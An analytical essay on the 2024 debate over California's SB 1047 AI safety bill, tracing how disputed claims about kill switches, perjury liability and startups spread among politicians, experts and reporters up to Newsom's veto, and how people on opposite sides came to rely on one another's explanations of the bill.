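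### How Lofgren's account changed

Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August, five weeks after his July letter. In her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, she argued that small companies depend on advanced models that big companies publish, and that the big companies would stop publishing if the law held them liable for other people's misuse. The letter doesn't mention perjury or jail, or claim that startups would have to comply with the bill.

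She did repeat the shutdown claim. In her paragraph on open-source models, she wrote that developers would have to add kill switches able to turn off an AI system "at any time", and that no entrepreneur would build a product on such a system. A developer that hosts its own model can already cut off customers, so the rule would create a new risk for entrepreneurs only if it applied to copies that other people had downloaded.

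Lofgren wrote that she had carefully reviewed the bill's proposals, but she cited none of its clauses. In her four footnotes, she cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the effects of open models, a Google post about the research behind today's language models, a news report that Meta was withholding a model from Europe, and a federal report advising the government not to restrict open-weight models for now. These sources helped her case for open models but could not show what SB 1047 required. She did not cite Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, whose article against the bill had appeared the day before.

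Wiener replied to Lofgren on 11 August. He answered her point about shutdown directly, writing that the duty applied only to a model "in the developer's possession" and that the bill was "clear" about this. The bill was less clear than he said, because the July text's wording about control applied only to derivatives. He didn't answer her claim that liability would discourage large companies from publishing models that small ones use. He wrote instead that the bill "does not apply to startups or smaller companies", which she had not disputed.

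Four days later, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. The Los Angeles Times (2024) named the others as Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Their letter repeated at least two passages from Lofgren's first letter almost word for word: the warning that companies might "simply not release models in California", which Gandhi quoted, and the claim that the bill made firms follow NIST guidance "which does not yet exist", which Lovely quoted.

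Wiener had already disputed both points when the members repeated them, but he had not told Lofgren that developers only had to consider NIST's guidance.

Lofgren's account had changed by 19 August. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged, in a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas copied to Newsom, that the latest amendments had added "flexibility and clarity". They praised the new public reporting requirements and did not mention kill switches. They still thought the standards for testing AI were underdeveloped, but no longer wrote that the bill required firms to follow them.

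They also used the supporters' usual answer about startups, that only a few major firms would have to comply, as an argument against the bill. If the rules covered so few companies, they argued, those companies could influence the regulators to protect their own position. They also objected that a California law would not stop someone in another state from publishing a dangerous model that Californians could then download. This assumed that the bill did not cover developers outside California, but Wiener had said in his reply to Lofgren that it did.

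The letter to Rivas doesn't mention that reply. It credits the amendments, which the Assembly formally adopted the same day, according to the legislative record on FastDemocracy. The two members attached a memo on the amendments by the science committee's Democratic staff. The most likely reason for the change is therefore the new wording, which their own staff had read, although Wiener's reply may have prompted the staff to reread the shutdown clause.

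Supporters changed their account of the bill less. Gandhi said the shutdown rule covered models "within the control of the original developer", which matched the amended text better than Wiener's word "possession". But Gandhi still said the bill really covered only models from "billion- and trillion-dollar companies", although it had no company-size test.

### The experts and the people who cited them

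*‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (Li, 2024) appeared in Fortune on 6 August, when the 3 July version of the bill was in print. Li made the shutdown claim more directly than Lofgren did. She wrote that developers would worry that programs they "download and build on will be deleted", and that the kill switch would devastate the open-source community. Her argument about universities, where students work with open-weight models, depended on the same reading of the bill.

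She did not mention jail. She wrote that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not predict every use of their models, though few of them could have afforded to train a model the bill covered. She also described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million. The July text required both for a model trained from scratch, so her version made the bill look broader. She did tell readers that academic models of the time fell below the threshold.

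A February 2026 copy of the article has no note about the amended shutdown rule. Newspapers and magazines seldom update opinion articles when a bill changes. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, was still sending people to this one on 16 August, the day after the Assembly's fiscal committee approved the new wording. Her statement, in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and referred "interested parties" to Li. She also linked to Lofgren's first letter and to the one from the eight House members. She wrote that Lofgren had expressed serious concerns to Wiener but didn't mention that he had answered them five days earlier. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reported that she still objected after the Assembly passed the bill.

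Of the members of Congress, Khanna made the startup claim most plainly. His statement, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce dates to 13 August, called the bill "punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Wiener had told Lofgren two days earlier that the bill did not apply to either group.

Business groups cited the politicians. As early as 9 August, CalChamber (2024) cited Lofgren's first letter alongside Li's article, including Li's warning about the kill switch. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the same letter and Khanna's statement in a letter to Newsom. A coalition letter of 27 August, published by the R Street Institute, cited the eight House members' letter. A governor's aide who followed these references would have found Lofgren's first letter, including the kill-switch passage that she left out of her later letter to Rivas.

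Quoting the bill could not refute Andrew Ng's main written argument against it, which was that developers could not know what a future jury would find reasonable. Ng had also heard from Wiener directly. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, a Fortune report of 15 July, quoted Ng as saying that the senator "didn't say much during our call" and that the changes had not addressed the concerns many people in technology shared. Ng was speaking after the publication of the 3 July version, which included the cost threshold and the definition of reasonable assurance.

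Wiener defended the bill at Y Combinator's headquarters in late July, but Garry Tan, the company's head, told the San Francisco Chronicle afterwards that he had not changed his mind. The Chronicle's report appears in GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

### What reporters did with the claims

Goldman's article, the Chronicle's report and a second Fortune article, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024), handle the disputed claims in three different ways. They are not a representative sample, and because all three appeared after Wiener's letter of 1 July, they can't show whether his corrections changed the coverage.

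| Report | Jail for mistakes | Startups | Shutdown of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman, 15 July | Certificate under penalty of perjury stated as fact, correctly; jail not mentioned | $100 million threshold stated as fact; harm to startups attributed to critics | Not mentioned |
| San Francisco Chronicle, mid-August | Perjury charges if a certified model "were to then run amok" stated as fact; jail attributed to Tan and others | Thresholds reported; harm to startups attributed to Tan and others | Not mentioned |
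| Brice, 26 August | Described as a former criminal penalty for lying | $100 million threshold stated as fact; harm to small developers attributed to Li | Shutdown duty stated as fact, without its limit to models the developer controls |

None of the three compared a disputed claim with the relevant clause and told readers whether the claim was right. The correction about startups got through best, perhaps because it included a number that fits in one sentence. Goldman wrote that the bill covered only companies that both spent more than $100 million and used a high level of computing power. This was more accurate than Li's description three weeks later but, like Wiener's usual summary, left out fine-tuning. Goldman also quoted Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who pointed out that public bodies, charities or groups of researchers might train covered models. This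 was a better objection than the claim about startups, because the definition did not depend on the type of organisation developing the model.

The correction about perjury was less successful. Wiener had explained in July that perjury means knowingly lying, but the Chronicle's report said that developers could previously have faced charges if they certified a model as reasonably safe and it later went wrong. It then attributed the claim about jail to opponents. A reader would have thought that opponents had drawn a natural conclusion from a real clause. Brice correctly described the offence as "lying to the government", but only after the clause had been removed.

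Two other errors favoured Wiener's side. Goldman, writing in a national magazine, repeated the one correction Wiener had got wrong, that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred. She attributed it to him but did not say that the bill's text at the time allowed earlier suits. Brice gave the maximum fines as $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, but those figures applied to operators of computing clusters. The developer of a $100 million model could have faced a first fine of about $10 million.

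Even after the final text appeared, news reports tended to leave out that the shutdown rule covered only models "controlled by a developer." Supporters had needed that qualification to answer critics. MPR News (2024), which carried NPR's report on the veto, told its audience that companies would have had to enable a "kill switch" for systems that people misused or that went rogue, but did not mention that downloaded copies were exempt. Fortune (2024), also reporting the veto, gave the $100 million threshold as fact.

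A law firm also left out a qualification. In September, Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) listed the bill's "applicability to startups and open source AI developers" among the reasons for opposition. The firm was right that no clause exempted startups, but the phrase alone suggests that the bill would have affected far more of them than it actually would have.

### When misstatement became the story

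The newsletter Transformer and the journalist Garrison Lovely compared claims with the bill's text. Their joint article, *Lies and deception*, argued that Andreessen Horowitz started false claims that more respected people then repeated. They traced the claims from the firm to Li, then to Pelosi and other House members, and finally to OpenAI, whose letter against the bill cited those members.

Pelosi cited Li and Lofgren by name, and Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* reports that the letter from the House members also cited Li prominently. The evidence that Andreessen Horowitz influenced Li is weaker. The firm had invested in her company, and the article rightly complained that Fortune's readers weren't told, but she could have read the shutdown clause herself and reached the same conclusion. Li later defended her role in a statement quoted in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon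 Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a news report reposted on a blog. She argued that if a startup was a conflict of interest, the same applied to the leaders of Big Tech, who had the biggest seat at the table.

Transformer and Lovely were right that the bill never required proof of perfect safety and that Y Combinator's statement about jail was false. They were too confident about shutdown when they quoted Wiener's claim that the bill had "never required" developers to be able to shut down derivatives they no longer controlled. Read literally, the bill's published text did require this until June. Like Wiener, they called Andreessen Horowitz's accurate statement about criminal liability misleading.

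The article mostly lacked evidence that the people it accused of "lies" knew their claims were false. A false statement about a bill may come from haste, an outdated version of the text or someone else's summary. Li, for example, had a defensible reading of a badly drafted clause. The article did distinguish the people it accused from Dean Ball and the journalist Timothy Lee, whose criticism it described as in good faith.

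Some opponents also held on to their claim that the bill was a plot by the largest AI companies to control their own regulators, even after OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. The Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* said that no opponent had admitted the mistake, as far as its author knew. He supported the bill and so wasn't neutral, but the three companies' opposition was public. Their opposition did not rule out the milder worry in Lofgren and Eshoo's letter that covered companies might gain influence over a regulator whether or not they had wanted the law.

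### What Newsom gave as his reasons

Opponents kept writing letters after the August amendments. In a coalition letter for the Assembly's floor vote, dated 23 August and published by the trade group CCIA (2024), they acknowledged that recent changes had "touched on" the concern about perjury. They thus softened the jail claim seven weeks after Wiener had explained why it was wrong, and after the legislature had removed the perjury clause.

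The complaint about shutdowns persisted in the 6 September letter in which CalChamber (2024) and its allies asked Newsom for a veto. In its first paragraph, they objected to "unrealistic guarantees", liability "regardless of culpability" and kill switches. The bill did contain a shutdown requirement, but it contained no guarantee. Liability "regardless of culpability" is also hard to reconcile with a duty of reasonable care, which makes a developer's fault the main question.

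Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. MPR News reported that in his veto message he called it well-intentioned but objected that it concentrated on the largest models, and warned about "smaller, specialized models". Fortune reported that he wanted a future bill to deal with AI in high-risk settings, which suggests he thought SB 1047 covered too many uses.

The governor's first objection was that the bill left out small models. This is incompatible with the broad version of the startup claim, that the bill covered every small developer, so he probably did not believe that version. MPR News blurred the difference between small models and small companies by paraphrasing him as talking about "smaller upstarts". He had written about models, and large companies can also build small ones.

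MPR News, Fortune and the IAPP did not report the other two claims among the governor's reasons. Their absence is good evidence that he did not want to defend them in public, but weak evidence that he had read the corrections. He may have left them out because the perjury clause was no longer in the bill, and because a policy objection to the bill's whole approach was harder to refute than a claim about what a clause said.

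### Accounts of who influenced him

Supporters mostly attributed the veto to political pressure. Lovely's article in Jacobin blamed a "tech industry pressure campaign", and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* made the same charge in its title. *Lies and deception* had reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. If so, the firm had unusual access to him, but that doesn't show which arguments he accepted. Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, contrasted his decision with public opinion in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024).

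Other accounts stressed Pelosi's role. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* described her as close to Newsom and her intervention as the culmination of opposition among Bay Area Democrats. It also said the intervention was "widely" seen as an attempt to undercut Wiener, but the passage names nobody who held this view. Brice, citing Politico, had given a possible motive a month earlier. Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat in Congress, and Pelosi's daughter Christine might also run for it. This is speculation about Pelosi's motive, and it would not show that Newsom vetoed the bill for her sake.

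In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren explained her support for the veto by saying that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should make them. She did not repeat her warning about kill switches. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had supported the bill, asked Pelosi and others to work in Congress on the parts that opponents had said they liked, such as whistleblower protection.

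The best-documented sign of influence concerns Li. On the day of the veto, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named her first among three experts who would help the state develop guardrails for generative AI. The others were Tino Cuéllar, a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on computing research, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Newsom clearly trusted Li's judgement, but he could have trusted it without accepting her reading of the shutdown clause. She had also argued that the bill set an arbitrary threshold, and his main objection was close to that argument.

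## Which explanations both sides relied on

Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li as an adviser, but that doesn't show whether he relied on her account of the bill. It is easier to tell with other readers. Opponents trusted a document if they cited it for what the bill said, conceded a point because of it, or agreed to argue from its description of the bill, whereas praise from the writer's own side isn't evidence of that trust.

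The two sides relied on few of the same documents. Both quoted the bill and, with some qualification, both relied on Anthropic's July letter asking for amendments. Otherwise, people on opposite sides mostly came to agree on what the bill said by talking to each other.

### Who sent readers where

The Future of Life Institute's FAQ from late August recommends the bill, the campaign's FAQ and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide*. An opponent's essay from the summer ends with eight links, including Context Fund's analysis, Jeremy Howard's comment and an R Street article, but none to the bill, a committee analysis or the campaign's website. Dean Ball's *SB 1047 is Amended* refers readers to his earlier posts and, for a broader summary, to the news site TechCrunch. None of these three documents recommends any of the other side's main explainers.

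The supporters' sources were also less independent than they looked. Zvi Mowshowitz read the bill, but he took his list of the August amendments, with slight edits, from a page he called "a good and accurate summary". The list's first item nearly repeats the first item in Calvin's campaign overview, so the list probably came from one of the bill's sponsors. Someone who read the campaign's site and then turned to the *Guide* for a second opinion would partly have been reading the same work twice. Scott Alexander, initially a sceptic according to *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, changed his mind after reading Mowshowitz, so his endorsement wasn't a separate check on the text either.

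Some readers who questioned the bill accepted a supporter's description of it and argued about the policy. One sceptical commenter on Alexander's post called both his summary and Mowshowitz's good, then asked who would police the bill and why anyone expected the state to keep its rules up to date. Aaron Roth had likewise used lines from the *Guide* as evidence of what the bill required when he questioned it on Scott Aaronson's blog. Examples of supporters using Ball in this way are harder to find. Mowshowitz read him mainly to answer him, and the journalists who called his criticism good-faith were praising it rather than relying on his explanation of the bill.

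Both sides used committee analyses, but different ones. Ball and the opponent's essay quoted Senate Appropriations staff on incarceration costs, while Wiener accepted the amendments set out by the Assembly's privacy committee. In his August post, Ball does not mention the page where that committee's staff tried to correct misconceptions about the bill.

Anthropic's letter came closest to being a document both sides relied on. Wiener adopted many of its proposals, and Ball thought it sensible and hoped it would lead to a compromise. But Ball acknowledged that "some dispute" his reading of what it proposed on liability.

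### What Calvin and Ball agreed on

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, twice brought together Ball; Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors; and Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur trying to improve public argument about AI. The first conversation, *Emergency Pod*, took place in May, when Wiener's office was telling Labenz there would be many chances to amend the bill. Labenz suggested several amendments and planned to take listeners' best ideas to Wiener the following week.

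The August amendments had been published by the second conversation, The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Calvin listed the changes, and Labenz restated the bill, crediting Mowshowitz. Ball said, "on a factual basis, it's all correct". This is the clearest case of an opponent accepting the other side's explanation, since Ball had publicly criticised the bill since the day after its text appeared and had good reason to look for mistakes.

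| Subject | What Calvin and Ball agreed on | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | Reasonable care had replaced reasonable assurance | Whether AI developers already owed that duty in practice |
| State guidance | The Frontier Model Division was gone, and guidance would not bind developers | Whether guidance would work like rules anyway, and whether California should write it |
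| Audits | The state would make rules for auditors | Whether it could use those rules against open models |
| Fine-tuning | The original developer kept some responsibility for versions that others fine-tuned for under $10 million | How heavy a burden this put on Meta |
| Reach | The bill covered companies doing business in California | Whether one state should set rules for the whole country |

Ball worried that the state might tell auditors to examine how customers used a model. He argued that the developer of an open-weight model could never pass such an audit because it has no records of that use. He admitted that he hadn't thought this through in detail, and Calvin had already described the planned rules as narrow ones about how to conduct a fair audit.

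In his restatement, Labenz mixed up the Division and the board that supervised it, and nobody corrected him. He said that in its original form the board was "just no longer there", but the August amendments had abolished the Division and enlarged the board from five members to nine.

The agreement in the table's last row was also mistaken. Ball told listeners "as a factual matter" that the bill applied to companies doing business in California, although in February he could not tell how far it reached. Later he guessed that Meta might publish its next Llama model under a licence that excluded Californians. Calvin replied that the bill applied to companies that did business or had their headquarters in California, so Meta would also have to leave Menlo Park. Ball said he had been "just transparently wrong".

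His concession was probably right in practice, because if Meta had stayed in Menlo Park, it would still have been building and releasing its models in California. But neither of Calvin's two tests was in the bill, as Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out at the start of the month. Wiener's description of the bill's reach had persuaded its first public critic even though nothing in the text supported that description. Agreement between opponents is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, especially when nobody is looking at the clause itself.

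The two sides argued longest about existing law. Supporters said the duty of reasonable care changed little because companies already owed it. Calvin told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that software companies wrongly assume nobody can sue them whatever happens. He said they draw this lesson from Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from many lawsuits over what users post.

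Ball thought Wiener had overstated this point. Software licences often disclaim liability, he said, and people rarely win negligence suits against developers, so courts might have treated AI the same way if the bill had failed. Calvin granted that few such suits had succeeded, but replied that a disclaimer is a contract between a developer and its user, and a bank hacked with the model's help has never signed it. He also pointed to the opioid lawsuits, which had seemed unlikely to succeed until the harm became enormous. Ball answered that software makers do not pay for the billions of dollars in damage that cyberattacks cause each year, and that this was part of why the industry had done so well.

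By then they were disagreeing about what judges would do after a disaster. Newman had noticed the same pattern in the wider debate. Everyone could see the bill's language, he said, but people disagreed about how officials, lawyers and AI companies would respond to it.

### The Lawfare discussions

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also put Ball in conversation with people who could correct him. *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism* (Ball, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a July episode, began with Ball's summary of the bill, which left out his objections. The summary still included the test of whether a harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model, although the legislature had removed that test two weeks before the episode appeared. The panel, which included two law professors, went straight on to whether Congress or the states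 should regulate AI.

Alan Rozenshtein, one of the professors, was on the critics' side and had just written an article with Ball arguing that Congress should make such decisions. But he conceded that under current Supreme Court precedent it would be hard to show that California was violating the dormant Commerce Clause. He said this a month before Andreessen Horowitz made the constitutional argument to Wiener.

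*Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) discussed the final text five days after the veto. Rozenshtein described the bill as a kind of negligence law that the state could enforce even before any harm. Kevin Frazier, another law professor, and Ball agreed. Ball added that nobody knew what "reasonable care" or "materially enabled" would mean for a frontier model. On Labenz's podcast, he had imagined a cyberattack in which investigators knew which model the attacker had used but not what the attacker had asked it. In his scenario, an ambitious prosecutor brings the case anyway, and one judge's opinion sets the standard for everyone.

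Frazier recalled Wiener insisting to him that the bill's language was not ambiguous, apparently in their interview of 5 August (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*). If so, Wiener was defending the July text, which still said "reasonable assurance". Rozenshtein was forgiving, and said that legislators commonly find their own bills clearer than other readers do.

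Rozenshtein then said that, as he read it, the bill "basically banned open source", partly because users could remove any kill switch from a downloaded model. Ball, who was also worried about open models, corrected him, saying that in fairness the drafters had removed the kill switch requirement for open-source models. Frazier added that a company spending over $10 million on fine-tuning would still need to be able to shut down its own version. Ball and Frazier had the rule nearly right, but the precise test was whether the developer controlled the copy. Rozenshtein accepted the correction, though Ball still could not see how the bill would be compatible with the far more capable open models he expected within a few years.

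In the same episode, Rozenshtein recommended Mowshowitz's commentary on Newsom's veto message, while noting that the two probably disagreed about AI safety. He used the commentary to show that the governor's reasons were inconsistent, so the recommendation is weak evidence of whether he would have relied on the *Guide* for an explanation of the bill.

### Why people believed one another

Legal training probably helps to explain Rozenshtein's caution about the constitutional argument, but lawyers' explanations also drew correction and criticism. Ball, who had told his own readers that he was not a lawyer, had to correct Rozenshtein on open-source models. Calvin called part of the letter from Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer "a little bit sloppy" because it treated licence disclaimers as protection from lawsuits in general.

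The two sides did not rely much on neutral institutions either. Neither the August podcast nor the October one cited a law firm's note, although the firms had no public position on the bill. Anthropic, a company the bill would have regulated, had more influence on both sides. Ball told Lawfare's listeners that its complaints were "very reasonable". One was that the original whistleblower rules would have covered janitors and cafeteria staff. It worried Frazier that legislators and commentators had paid so much attention to a few large AI companies. Legislative staff had a neutral role, but opponents could reasonably have seen advocacy in the California State Assembly's June analysis of the bill. In it, staff quoted at length from an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned about weak oversight of AI companies, and wrote that the bill was meant to strengthen the companies'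 obligations to share what they knew.

Mowshowitz's *Guide* quoted the bill so readers could check its explanations, which probably made it more useful to sceptics such as Roth. But Ball accepted Calvin's and Labenz's accounts even though neither man read out a clause of the bill.

Both sides may also have been more willing to rely on writers who admitted errors. Mowshowitz asked readers to report any deleted words he had copied by mistake, and Ball warned that many provisions had changed since his first post. But Ball also adopted Wiener's account, even though Wiener never answered the objection about the bill's reach.

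An explainer did not need to have changed his mind about the bill for the other side to accept his account. Labenz had leaned towards the bill in May, nearly withdrew his support when he thought the board would be too powerful, and supported it again in August. Calvin had supported it throughout, as his job required, and Ball still found no fault with his summary.

The best explanation is that people believed a statement when it went against the speaker's own side, as with Ball's correction about the kill switch, Rozenshtein's remark about the Constitution and Calvin's admission about negligence suits. These are only three examples, all from friendly conversations. Labenz said in May that none of his guests held extreme positions, and the same exchanges might have gone worse among people who did.

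### A test of membership

In October, Frazier said the bill had become a "litmus test" for the AI safety community. He thought the community accepted people who supported the bill and would not warmly welcome anyone who didn't. People on social media described opponents of the bill as supporting the end of the world and its supporters as hating innovation.

If Frazier was right, any document would have struggled to seem neutral. An accurate explainer published in August had to say that the bill did not ban open models or require proof of perfect safety, and a suspicious reader could take either statement as campaigning. The one-sided reading recommendations fit his account, but Calvin and Ball's conversations don't, since Ball opposed the bill to the end and Calvin still wanted to work with him on later policy. Frazier was also giving an impression, not reporting a survey. The test probably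 applied more to people's positions on the bill than to their descriptions of it.

Better explanations could not have resolved some of the opposition. Ball ended the August episode by saying that the bill had "bad vibes" because the industry disliked it and researchers were lukewarm, and conceded that this was not a substantive argument. In July, Rozenshtein had warned that some AI safety advocates assumed everyone would agree with them if they explained themselves better. He thought people weighed the risks and benefits of AI differently.

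Participants later gave the process mixed reviews. In August, Calvin praised online readers for finding problems that the drafters had missed, including that a fixed computing threshold would cover more and more people as computing got cheaper. Ball agreed that the process was healthier than most policy fights. After the veto, he complained that Wiener and his allies had been unwilling to change core provisions "until the very end". That complaint is too harsh, because the June amendments had already removed the rule on cheap models with similar performance, one of his main objections in February. Ball also thought that some of the bill's ideas, including transparency, audits and whistleblower protection, could be productive on their own.

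In 2025, SB 53 addressed transparency and whistleblower protection. Newman, who had avoided taking a side on the podcast, called SB 53 "a reasonable and well-informed approach" in a California State Senate press release. Wiener returned to Lawfare that October to discuss the new law and what he had learned from the fight over SB 1047.
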